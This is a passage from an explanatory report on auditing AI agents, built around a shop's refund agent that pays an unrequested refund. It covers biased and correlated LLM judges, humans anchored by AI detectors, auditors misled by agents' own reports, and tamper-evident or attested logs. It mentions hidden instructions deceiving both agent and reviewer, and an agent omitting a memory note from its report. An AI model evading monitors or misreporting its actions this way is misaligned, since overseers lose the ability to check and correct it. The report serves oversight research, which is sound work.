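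Khullar and colleagues point out that moving the review to a fresh context is an easy fix. Their tasks were short, so the size of the bias after many turns is unknown.

### Whether models favour their own work

A fresh context would help less if models still recognised and favoured their own work, a behaviour called self-preference. Two studies from 2026 suggest that most of the self-preference reported in several earlier studies has another cause.

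*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) starts with cases where a model prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one. A model that got a question wrong is probably a poor judge of that question, whoever wrote the answers. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge still chose it. If the judge chose its own wrong answer more often than that, only the excess counts as self-preference.

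The baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average. On a reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points remained after correcting for the baseline. Much more of the effect remained for some models, such as Gemma 2 9B, with 22.9 of 43.5 points left on a set of open-ended requests. Most of the models are old as of October 2026.

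Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having models choose from ready-made story elements. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 elements from a set of 200. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the remaining difference was 0.003 points.

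In a second experiment, the judges were told that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. The difference was in this direction for all ten judges.

This seems to contradict Khullar and colleagues, who found that stating the author made little difference, but the measured effects differ less than the conclusions suggest. In the patch tests, average ratings under different labels were usually within half a point of each other on a scale from 0 to 10, or 5% of the scale. The 0.4-point shift that Chae and colleagues found on a scale from 1 to 7 is 7%. Khullar and colleagues call the label effect weak because placing an action in the model's own turn moved ratings much more,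 whereas Chae and colleagues tested only labels. Story selections are also a matter of taste, so a label probably influences them more than it influences judgments about a security flaw.

The correction for quality doesn't account for the bias in the patch tests either, because it applies to comparisons between different answers, and Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same action. The results are consistent if models hardly favour their own work when it is anonymous, favour it a little when a label attributes it to them, and favour it strongly when they have just produced it in the same conversation. The three studies used different models and tasks, so this reading is plausible but not established. For the shop, it suggests reviewing each decision in a fresh context, with no mention of who made it.

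### What a fresh copy still shares

A fresh copy that doesn't see the agent's memory notes may avoid the mistakes those notes caused, but it still has every fault that comes from the model's training. It also reads the same customer messages, so a hidden instruction in them that deceived the agent will probably deceive the copy too.

Another version of the model differs somewhat in its training, and another vendor's model differs more. To find out how much these differences help, the auditor needs to know how often two reviewers miss the same fault.

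### The probability that both reviewers miss

Let $M_A$ be 1 if reviewer A misses a fault and 0 otherwise, and define $M_B$ in the same way for reviewer B. If both have the same miss rate $p$, each variable has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Their correlation $\rho$ is their covariance divided by that variance:

$$\rho = \frac{\Pr(\text{both miss}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Rearranging gives

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

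If the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0 and both miss a fault with probability $p^2$. If they always miss the same faults, $\rho$ is 1 and the second reviewer adds nothing.

If each reviewer has a miss rate of 10% and their misses have a correlation of 0.44, the probability that both miss a faulty refund is $0.01 + 0.44 \times 0.09 = 0.0496$. Out of 1,000 faulty refunds, about 50 get past both reviewers, compared with 10 if their misses were unrelated. The first reviewer misses 100 in either case, but the second catches about 50 of those instead of 90.

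A similar calculation gives the value of a larger panel. If $n$ reviewers have the same miss rate and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the share of the panel that misses a fault has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

For $m$ independent reviewers the variance would be $p(1-p)/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the panel's effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

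The formula comes from survey research, where neighbours often give similar answers and so provide less information than the same number of strangers. At a correlation of 0.44, nine reviewers are worth 2.0 independent votes, and no panel can be worth more than $1/0.44$, or about 2.3.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses both formulas in a proposal for grading an auditor's independence. It derives the 0.44 from a published result about a panel of nine models.

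### Panels of different models

That panel comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026). Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common answer counted as correct.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. So if nine models all approve a refund, their agreement may be much weaker evidence than it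 looks.

Choosing judges from different vendors did little to reduce the correlation between them. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different vendors, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairs from the same family were correlated only about 0.05 more than other pairs. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

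Some of the items are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people isn't necessarily wrong. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) reports on a panel of ten judges, built from five small open-weight models with two different prompts each. The judges chose between pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set that marks one answer in each pair as better. Their average correlation was 0.21, and together they were worth 3.51 independent votes. Judges built on the same model were less correlated than judges built on different models, by 0.08. On a second test set, UltraFeedback, they were more correlated, by 0.19, and the panel was worth 3.36 votes. Model family can therefore matter, but judges from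 different families were still far from independent.

The study also tested two judges trained from the same Qwen model that differed only in the random seed used for training. Their error correlations were 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Adding the second judge to a panel increased the panel's value by 0.11 votes. An organization that moves from one version of a model to a close relative will probably see a similarly small gain.

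More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right on 91–93% of 400 RewardBench pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together counted as only 1.41 independent votes.

Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Suppose the benchmark labels the worse answer as better in 4% of pairs, and each judge makes unrelated mistakes on another 4%. Each judge would then appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the labels barely changed the result for their ten small judges. But those judges made so many mistakes that a few wrong labels would have little noticeable effect.

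The errors of frontier and small models were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models raised the panel from 1.88 to 3.83 effective votes. But the larger panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, still below the 93.3% for the three models from different companies. The number of effective votes measures how little the judges repeat each other's errors, so a bad judge can raise it by making many errors of its own. The shop therefore needs to know an auditor's miss rate as well as how closely its errors correlate with the agent's.

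None of these panels audited an agent. They classified sentences or compared answers, and correlations may be higher or lower for refund decisions.

### Faults that every reviewer misses

Some faults might defeat every reviewer of a certain kind, however many there are. A hidden instruction that works on a whole family of models could be one. Reliability engineers have a model for this, which they developed for backup parts that fail together, and Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to auditors. With probability $\gamma$, a common cause makes every reviewer miss the fault. Otherwise each reviewer misses it independently with probability $q$. The miss rate of one reviewer and the probability that all $k$ reviewers miss are

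$$p = \gamma + (1-\gamma)q, \qquad \Pr(\text{all } k \text{ miss}) = \gamma + (1-\gamma)q^k$$

As the panel grows, $q^k$ shrinks towards zero but $\gamma$ remains, so adding similar reviewers cannot bring the panel's miss rate below $\gamma$. For a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.44, $\gamma$ is 4.6%, so nearly half of each reviewer's misses come from the common cause. In IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronics, the expected share of failures from a common cause is between 0.5% and 5% when the components differ in design.

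However, reviewers can also make the same mistakes without a common cause of this kind. The precedent is a software experiment, published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, with 27 versions of a program written independently from one specification. As Ghanem and Al-Bander recount, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. According to a theory from the same period, such failures happen because some inputs are hard for everybody, so even programs with no code in common fail on them.

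Difficulty can produce the same correlation as a common cause, but without a floor. The table uses figures from Ghanem and Al-Bander for the probability that every reviewer misses a fault. The last two columns have the same miss rate and the same correlation between pairs of reviewers.

| Reviewers | Unrelated misses | Common cause | Varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
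| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | Almost 0 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Measurements on pairs can't distinguish the last two columns, because they determine only the average miss probability and how much it varies from fault to fault. The common-cause model attributes as much of that variation as possible to faults that everyone is certain to miss, and treats all other faults as equally easy. If the other faults also differ in difficulty, they account for part of the variation, and the floor must be lower. So 4.6% is the highest floor the pair data allow, and the true floor could be zero. It takes panels of at least three to begin to separate the two models.

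Kohli's panel of nine judges, which had an average error rate of 32.5% and a correlation of 0.39, allows a rough check. With those values, the common-cause model predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 16% of items and all nine right on about 12%. If difficulty instead varies smoothly (following a beta distribution, as in the table), the predictions are about 5% and 29%. The observed figures were 5.1% and 29.0%. On that task, the shared errors look much more like the result of varying difficulty than of a single cause that makes every model fail, although a small floor could still be present.

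If the same is true of audits, extra reviewers would keep finding faults, but slowly, and they would also raise more false flags. The table counts a fault as caught if any reviewer flags it, and by the same rule a sound decision is wrongly flagged if any reviewer flags it. Nine reviewers who each wrongly flag 5% of sound refunds, independently of one another, would together flag 37% of them.

### A fixed rule

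A program can block any refund larger than the order, or any second refund on the same order, without a language model. Persuasive messages and memory notes don't affect it, and anyone who reruns it on the same data gets the same result. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. A second model might overlook it, but a program that matches invoices against orders and deliveries will find it every time.

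The same kind of program would pass the £38 refund because the order exists, the amount is right, and nobody has refunded it before. To catch this refund, the program would have to check whether the customer asked for one. A search for the word "refund" would miss "I want my money back" and would accept "I don't want a refund, I just want my parcel." The shop could have a language model read each message and fill in a field called "refund requested", but the program would then repeat every misreading by that model.

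Rules can also test the wrong thing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements by a company that tracks changes to web pages. Of 298 pages whose content had changed, 294 were still exactly the same length, so a rule that compared lengths would have missed nearly all the changes.

A rule and the agent share data and the assumptions of the rule's author. If both get order histories from software that cuts off long records, both will miss an earlier refund listed at the end. If a manager wrongly believes that every late parcel qualifies for a refund and writes this into both the agent's instructions and the rule, the rule will not catch any of the resulting mistakes.

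### A person

A human reviewer shares no software with the agent and can do things that other reviewers usually can't, such as telephoning the courier. But a person who only reads the record depends on the same evidence as the agent. If the order system wrongly lists a parcel as lost, both will probably approve the refund. Some cases are also hard for both people and models, for the reason the 1986 experiment illustrates.

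People share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate assumes the labellers are interchangeable and scores them against the most common answer from the same group of people, which is likely to favour them. It also doesn't measure how often a person and a model miss the same fault, which a shop needs to know before relying on a person to check its agent.

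### A person with an AI's summary

Few people have time to read whole trajectories, so a team may have a model summarise each one for its reviewer. Suppose the summary leaves out 10% of faults, and the reviewer misses 10% of those it includes. Together they miss 19%, whereas the reviewer would miss only 10% by reading the full record with the same care. If the reviewer reads the full record and the model separately reports what it finds, each still missing 10%, together they miss only 1%, provided their misses are unrelated. The first arrangement does worse because the reviewer can't correct the model's omissions.

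In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied how people work with such help. They asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping assistant, such as unsafe advice or invented product details. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with AI tools, and about half used the tools first. One tool suggested messages that might make the assistant fail. A second, the detector, classified any failure in the finished conversation, and a third drafted the report.

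With the tools, the average success rate per student rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and students tried a wider range of approaches. Messages that students wrote themselves also succeeded more often in the assisted session, at 12.9% compared with 4.4% without help. But the students judged whether their own attempts had succeeded, and in the assisted session they had the detector's output. The rise may therefore reflect a change in their judgement as well as better attempts.

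The students adopted much of what the tools wrote. The detector reported a failure in 275 of 310 assisted attempts, and in 96% of those the student recorded the same type of failure. Students submitted 160 reports when a draft was available and made no edits in 150 of them. One student said of working with the tools, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

The students' own verdicts are evidence against another explanation for the high agreement, that the detector was usually right. The students judged only 51 of the 310 attempts successful, so in at least 224 cases the detector reported a failure and the student did not record a success. In most of these cases the student still kept the detector's label for the type of failure. Readers of the finished reports would find it hard to tell which parts the student had considered.

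The shopping assistant and all the tools ran on Gemini 2.5. If the assistant and the detector share a blind spot, a student who relies on the detector acquires it too. The study can't show how often this happened, because no outside expert judged the conversations.

A shop can test its reviewers for this with a random sample of refunds. Some reviewers write down a verdict based on the full record before they see the model's assessment, while others see the assessment first. If the second group agrees with the model much more often, those reviewers are partly repeating its judgement, and the shop should not count their approval as a separate check.

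## Who controls the records an auditor relies on

An outside firm with no financial or technical connection to the refund agent may still repeat the agent's own account, because it can judge only the records it receives. Suppose the shop sends the firm a short report that the agent wrote after the refund: "Customer unhappy about late parcel and wanted her money back. Refunded £38." The customer had only asked where her parcel was, but the firm can't learn this from the report, so even a careful auditor would probably approve the refund.

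### An auditor that repeats the reports

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) measured how much an auditor loses by working from reports of this kind. In a simulated six-step supply chain, a different agent handled each step and saw only that step's information. Arslan planted an error at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. Each agent then reported whether it had noticed a problem, what it had observed, and at which step it thought the problem had begun.

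A different model, Qwen3-30B, audited each run twice to identify the step where the error had entered, once from the agents' reports and once from the raw documents. The table shows how often it was right.

| Agents' model | Runs | From the reports | From the raw documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | All | 26.0% | 63.9% |
| | An agent had named the true step | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| | No agent had named it | 4.1% | 60.3% |
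| Claude Haiku 4.5 | All | 63.2% | 63.3% |
| | An agent had named the true step | 80.6% | 69.1% |
| | No agent had named it | 8.7% | 69.4% |

A random guess among the five steps would be right 20% of the time. The auditor did much worse than that when no agent had named the true step, because it nearly always chose a step that some agent had suggested. Haiku's reports did not lower the auditor's overall accuracy, because Haiku's agents named the true step more often, and their suggestions helped when they did.

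Arslan next deleted the clause that named the suspected step from each report and left the observations in place. Where the agents had missed the true step, accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 8.7% to 35.4% for Haiku. Where an agent had named it, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 55.7% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 80.6% to 71.6% for Haiku. On these figures, deleting the clause raises overall accuracy if the agents miss the true step in more than about a quarter of runs. Haiku's agents missed it in 27%, so the deletion hardly changed their overall accuracy.

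Stronger auditors had the same weakness. When no agent had named the true step and the clause was still there, GPT-5 found the step in 5.0% of GPT-4.1 mini's runs and 16.0% of Haiku's, while Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 13.5% and 46.0%, respectively. The 26.0% came from a prompt stating that someone had introduced an error; a neutral prompt gave 38.2%.

Agents' false alarms also spread to the auditor. In runs without any error, the auditor named an innocent step in 34.4% of the cases where a GPT-4.1 mini agent had raised a false alarm, and in 62.6% of the cases where a Haiku agent had. It made no accusation in any of the 7,996 error-free runs where every agent had stayed silent. Arslan takes this as a sign that the auditor originates almost nothing, but those runs contained no errors, so the auditor was right to accuse no step.

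Both workplaces in the study are simulated, and its comparison of runs grouped by the agents' suggestions was exploratory. In the second workplace, a software delivery chain, deleting the clause helped even more where the agents were wrong and did no clear harm where they were right. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on the setting, and a shop would have to measure it on its own cases. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that the shop can withhold the conclusions from the auditor. For the refund, the auditor would read the customer's message and the payment record, reach a verdict, and only then see the agent's explanation.

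Nobody had tampered with the reports in this experiment, so protecting them would not have made the auditor more accurate. The raw documents were better evidence, but they would lose that advantage if someone at the shop could rewrite them.

### Who could falsify each kind of record

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3, ranking records by who could falsify them without detection. The table applies their four kinds of record to the refund.

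| Record | What the auditor receives | Who could still alter or invent it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's narrative | The agent's report on why it gave the refund | The agent, and anyone who can edit its report |
| The provider's log | Entries that separate software wrote during the run | The company that runs the agent, and its hosting company |
| A signed log with hashes held by an outside witness | The same entries, with proof that nobody has changed them since the witness received the hashes | The company, if it invents an entry before sending the hash |
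| A record produced under attestation | The same entries, with proof of which program wrote them | Someone who breaks the hardware protection or controls its keys |

The refund agent can leave the memory note out of its own report, but not out of a log that other software writes, unless the agent has access to that log. An administrator at the shop could later delete the note from the log without the auditor knowing.

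### Hash chains and outside witnesses

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change to the text gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. A hash chain links the entries of a log by including each entry's hash in the next calculation. If $r_i$ is entry $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

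$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

The refund run has six entries, with the memory note third and the payment last. The last hash, $h_6$, depends on all of them. If the administrator deletes the memory note from entry 3, the stored values of $h_3$ to $h_6$ no longer match the entries.

However, she can recompute those four hashes in a fraction of a second, and the chain will look intact again. If she also has the key that signs the log, she can sign the new version. A chain that only the shop holds therefore doesn't protect the auditor from the shop. Sending $h_6$ to an outside witness soon after the refund provides that protection. The witness doesn't receive the customer's message or any other entry, but its copy of $h_6$ won't match a log that someone changed afterwards.

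A busy log usually arranges its hashes in a tree. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The witness keeps the root. To prove that the payment belongs to a log of eight entries, the shop hands over the payment entry and three hashes: those of the entry next to it, the neighbouring pair and the other half of the tree. The auditor hashes the payment entry, combines the result with the three hashes in the same way, and checks that the final hash equals the root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it needs only about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. A similar method, called a consistency proof, shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. Web browsers rely on logs of this kind to detect fraudulent website certificates.

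An outside witness can't detect changes made to the log before the witness received the root. If the shop sends a root once a day, staff can rewrite the entry until the next root is sent. They could also invent a manager's approval and log it immediately, and all the proofs for that entry would be valid.

### What attestation adds

Attestation makes it much harder to invent a log entry. The agent's software runs in an enclave, a part of the computer that the processor isolates from the machine's owner. When the software starts, the processor computes a hash of its code and configuration, called a measurement. The software creates its own key for signing log entries. The processor then signs a report that links this key to the measurement, using a separate key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

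With all of this in place, Ghanem and Al-Bander's auditor would check the refund as follows:

1. Compare the measurement with the published one for the agent's software.
2. Confirm that the key that signed the entries is the one in the attestation report.
3. Check the signature on each entry that the audit relies on.
4. Check each entry's inclusion proof against the witness's root, and the consistency proofs between roots.
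5. Repeat the original check with a different model or a fixed rule, for example on whether the customer asked for a refund, and report any difference.

The first four steps would establish that the reviewed program retrieved the memory note and made the payment, and that nobody at the shop typed those entries. They would not establish that the refund was right, because running an agent inside an enclave does not stop it from giving unjustified refunds. If the courier wrongly reports the parcel as lost, the log will accurately record that false report.

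A measurement can also miss part of what was running. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of safety rules, most of which silently failed to load. A hash of the package would still have matched the published one, so the record also has to show which rules were in force at the time.

Researchers have used enclaves to run and certify individual benchmark tests, but attested records of a deployed agent's tool calls are still largely a proposal. Many agents send their text to a model hosted by another company, and an enclave around the agent's software doesn't cover that model. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove which model produced an answer, but Ghanem and Al-Bander think they aren't ready for the largest models.

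Attestation also adds protection only against some threats. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's analysis, it makes a difference only when someone might invent records. For a £38 refund, a witnessed log and the payment company's record are probably enough. Attestation makes more sense where a company has a strong reason to fabricate evidence, such as a large claim for damages.

### A genuine record of part of what happened

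All these protections concern a record's integrity, which is whether anyone has changed or invented it. They don't address coverage, which is whether the record includes everything relevant. Suppose the refund agent's software reads only the first ten lines of an order history, and an earlier refund on the same order is on line 12. The shop can hash, sign and attest those ten lines, and every check will succeed, but the record will contain no evidence of the earlier refund.

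Ghanem and Al-Bander report measurements of this problem from Certisyn, a company that provides verification services. Certisyn excluded 82 of the 3,413 public web addresses in its register because its software might have read only part of the response. For 74 of these, the software had recorded exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it would read. The other eight were compressed responses cut off at the same limit. A hash of any of these truncated responses would still have been correct for the part that was read. Certisyn, which also supplied the earlier finding about changed web pages that kept the same length, has a commercial interest in this subject, and web pages are not agents' logs. But its figures show that software does produce partial readings that look complete.

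Certisyn's proposed remedy, which Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt, is a declaration of scope attached to every record that a conclusion depends on. It has three fields, filled in here with invented details for the refund log:

- Completed or not: the software read every response in full, except for 14 order histories that it cut off at ten lines.
- Population: all tool calls by the refund agent from 1 to 31 August.
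- Exclusions: 212 calls from staff tests, and 9 calls that the logging software lost during a restart.

If a record has no such declaration, the auditor may draw conclusions only about what it contains. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the declaration separate from their grade for integrity, because knowing whether a record is complete doesn't establish whether it has been altered.

The declaration is a claim by the shop, so the auditor has to test it, for example against the payment company's statement. If the statement lists 1,012 refunds for August and the log contains 1,000, twelve are missing from the log, whatever the declaration contains.

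Missing approvals are harder to detect because no outside company has a list of them. Nian and colleagues point out that their measure of coverage can't distinguish a stage that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that the software might log the start and end of each stage. If the log had an entry for "approval stage skipped", an auditor would at least know that the logging software was working when the refund went out without a manager's approval.

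### A proposed architecture for agents' records

Many decisions involve agents from several companies, and no single company's log covers them all. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent, the booking agency's or the airline's could be at fault, and each company has only its own records.

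Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It proposes that every participant record its own part. An identifier travels with each request, along with a reference to the event that led to it, so that an auditor can put the pieces together afterwards. The draft describes four types of record:

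- Interaction records contain what people and agents said to each other, including instructions and approvals.
- Action records contain tool calls and similar events, captured where the action took effect.
- Delegation records show which agent passed authority to which, and with what limits.
- Authorization transition records show when a permission began, changed or ended.

For the refund, the customer's message would be an interaction record. The payment company would record the £38 payment from the request it received, not from the agent's later description. The shared identifier would connect the two records, so the auditor would see that the conversation behind the payment contained no refund request. The memory note would need its own entry, probably as a tool call. Even then, the references would show the order of events and which event prompted which, but the auditor would still need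 attribution methods to find out whether the note influenced the decision.

The draft combines attestation with a transparency log, a public or shared log that nobody can rewrite, but makes each optional. It also separates the store of audit records from the agent, because an agent's own records can't settle a dispute with an outsider. But it allows a cheaper arrangement in which each agent's operator runs the store, and Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this places more trust in the operator. A shop that chose this option could follow the architecture and still control all of its own evidence.

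The architecture doesn't protect against a service that refuses to record what happened, or against operators who all collude. It is also far from being a standard. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session to form an IETF working group on the subject, and the request was marked as declined on 6 July. The September version of the draft is still an individual submission, with no formal standing at the IETF.

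### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, in the text published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risky situations and to monitor the system after it goes on sale and while it is in use. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, recent amendments have postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the duty would not apply to it.

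Ghanem and Al-Bander also note that Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident. A company could therefore meet this duty with a log that its own staff can rewrite. The article doesn't require an outside witness or attestation either.

The EU AI Act also leaves room for argument about which events a company has to log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak human oversight. This is the paper's interpretation of the law, and a company might read its duty more narrowly.

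### The cost of better records

The most obvious problem with a log that nobody can rewrite is privacy. An agent's record can contain names, addresses, complaints and confidential business information, and nobody can easily remove a customer's data from such a log. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want to allow systems to register only a hash and keep the text elsewhere under normal access controls. The shop can then delete the text later, although the hash is useless to an auditor without it. Short, predictable text also needs random characters added before it is hashed, because otherwise anyone could guess the text and check the guess against the hash.

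Registering a hash still reveals that something happened at a certain time, and an identifier that stays with a request as it passes between companies can help them track a customer. The draft suggests encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it, or using a different one for each service.

Ghanem and Al-Bander would limit strong protection to the records on which the audit's conclusions rest. The shop would then keep less personal data for long periods, but it would have to choose which records to protect before anyone knows what the auditor will ask. It would certainly protect the payment entry, but it might well leave out the memory note, which looked unimportant until someone asked why the agent had paid.

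Storage is a smaller problem for text. If each run takes 200 kilobytes and the shop handles 10,000 runs a day, the logs grow by about 730 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store, and the hashes add very little. Saving what an auditor needs to rerun the agent could take much more space, because the memory and the order database change constantly and the auditor needs them as they were during the run.

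Logs can also expose trade secrets, such as the vendor's standing instructions and the design of its tools. An inclusion proof lets the vendor show the auditor that one entry is genuine without revealing the others. But if the vendor chooses which entries to show, the auditor can judge only the vendor's selection. The auditor could instead pick entry numbers at random and require the vendor to produce those entries.

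Attestation moves some of the trust from the shop to the chip manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, and anyone who obtained a manufacturer's keys could make false records look genuine. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that systems needing protection against such failures check the evidence against independent sources and register records with more than one transparency log. Each extra source or log costs money and adds another company for the auditor to assess.

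Many attribution methods need access to the model's probabilities or weights, which even a complete and attested log doesn't provide. Some developers also hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the "thought" in the shop's log may be a summary. Attestation could help prove that an auditor is testing the model that gave the refund, but only the developer can make that model available, and an outside firm has to negotiate for access.

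## Who appoints, pays and admits an external auditor

A company that lets an outside auditor in usually also chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The best evidence that this arrangement changes what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### Assigned auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits the plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm. In collaboration with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants. They left 240 of these under the existing system and changed four things for the other 233:

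- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the pool paid 52,500 rupees to the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

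Near the end, the colleges also took new measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. About 29% of those auditors' readings falsely put a pollutant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit passes and probably attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one.

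The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants they had been assigned, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. But some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new system placed 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

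Under the old system, audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. These safeguards did not prevent the false readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably never took all the samples.

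Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and checks alone would do little if a reputation for leniency still won the auditor its next client. Neither assignment nor checks would help if the fee didn't cover the work. Checking even 20% of readings can be quite effective, because an auditor who falsified ten would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them measured again.

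### How far the result applies to AI

*Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from J-PAL, the research centre that Duflo co-founded, says it seems reasonable to assume that adapted versions of the reform would produce similar results in other sectors. The journal article says more cautiously that the findings may not apply elsewhere, and this caution seems right for AI.

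In a pollution audit, a second team can sample the same chimney and compare its reading with a legal limit. A second auditor of the £38 refund can check about as clearly whether the customer asked for one. But no instrument measures whether the refund was reasonable, so two honest auditors could disagree. Paying auditors for accuracy would then mean paying them for agreeing with whoever did the second check.

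The regulator in Gujarat could also punish plants, and about 10% of those in the study had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before it began. An AI developer that faces no penalty for a bad audit has less reason to improve. Even in Gujarat, between 26% and 36% of the plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that share.

Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors. In the study's first year, 42 firms audited plants, but far fewer organisations could audit a leading AI developer. The experiment lasted two years, so it doesn't show whether assigned auditors would have grown closer to the plants over a decade.

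The failure of the old system is probably the more transferable result. Even with certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion, audits can be unreliable if the audited companies choose and pay their auditors and nobody checks the work. This matters for AI because most proposals begin with certification and conflict-of-interest rules.

### Proposals for independent AI auditors

The US government argued for outside auditors before AI agents were widely used. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, accepts that companies know their own systems best and that internal evaluation was the more mature practice. It still considers self-assessment unlikely to be enough, because a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would and often keeps the results private. It also reports an industry warning that forcing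 companies to publish their internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough. This warning is a good argument for having both kinds of assessment and publishing only the outside one.

NTIA's list of what an audit should cover is mostly about systems and procedures, such as whether the system suits its purpose and whether the company monitors it. The item most relevant to the refund is whether people can understand the system well enough to question whether its outputs are justified.

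The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, who want outside auditors to verify the safety and security claims of the leading developers. To protect independence, they propose that:

- auditors and developers disclose their financial relationships;
- standard terms of engagement stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor;
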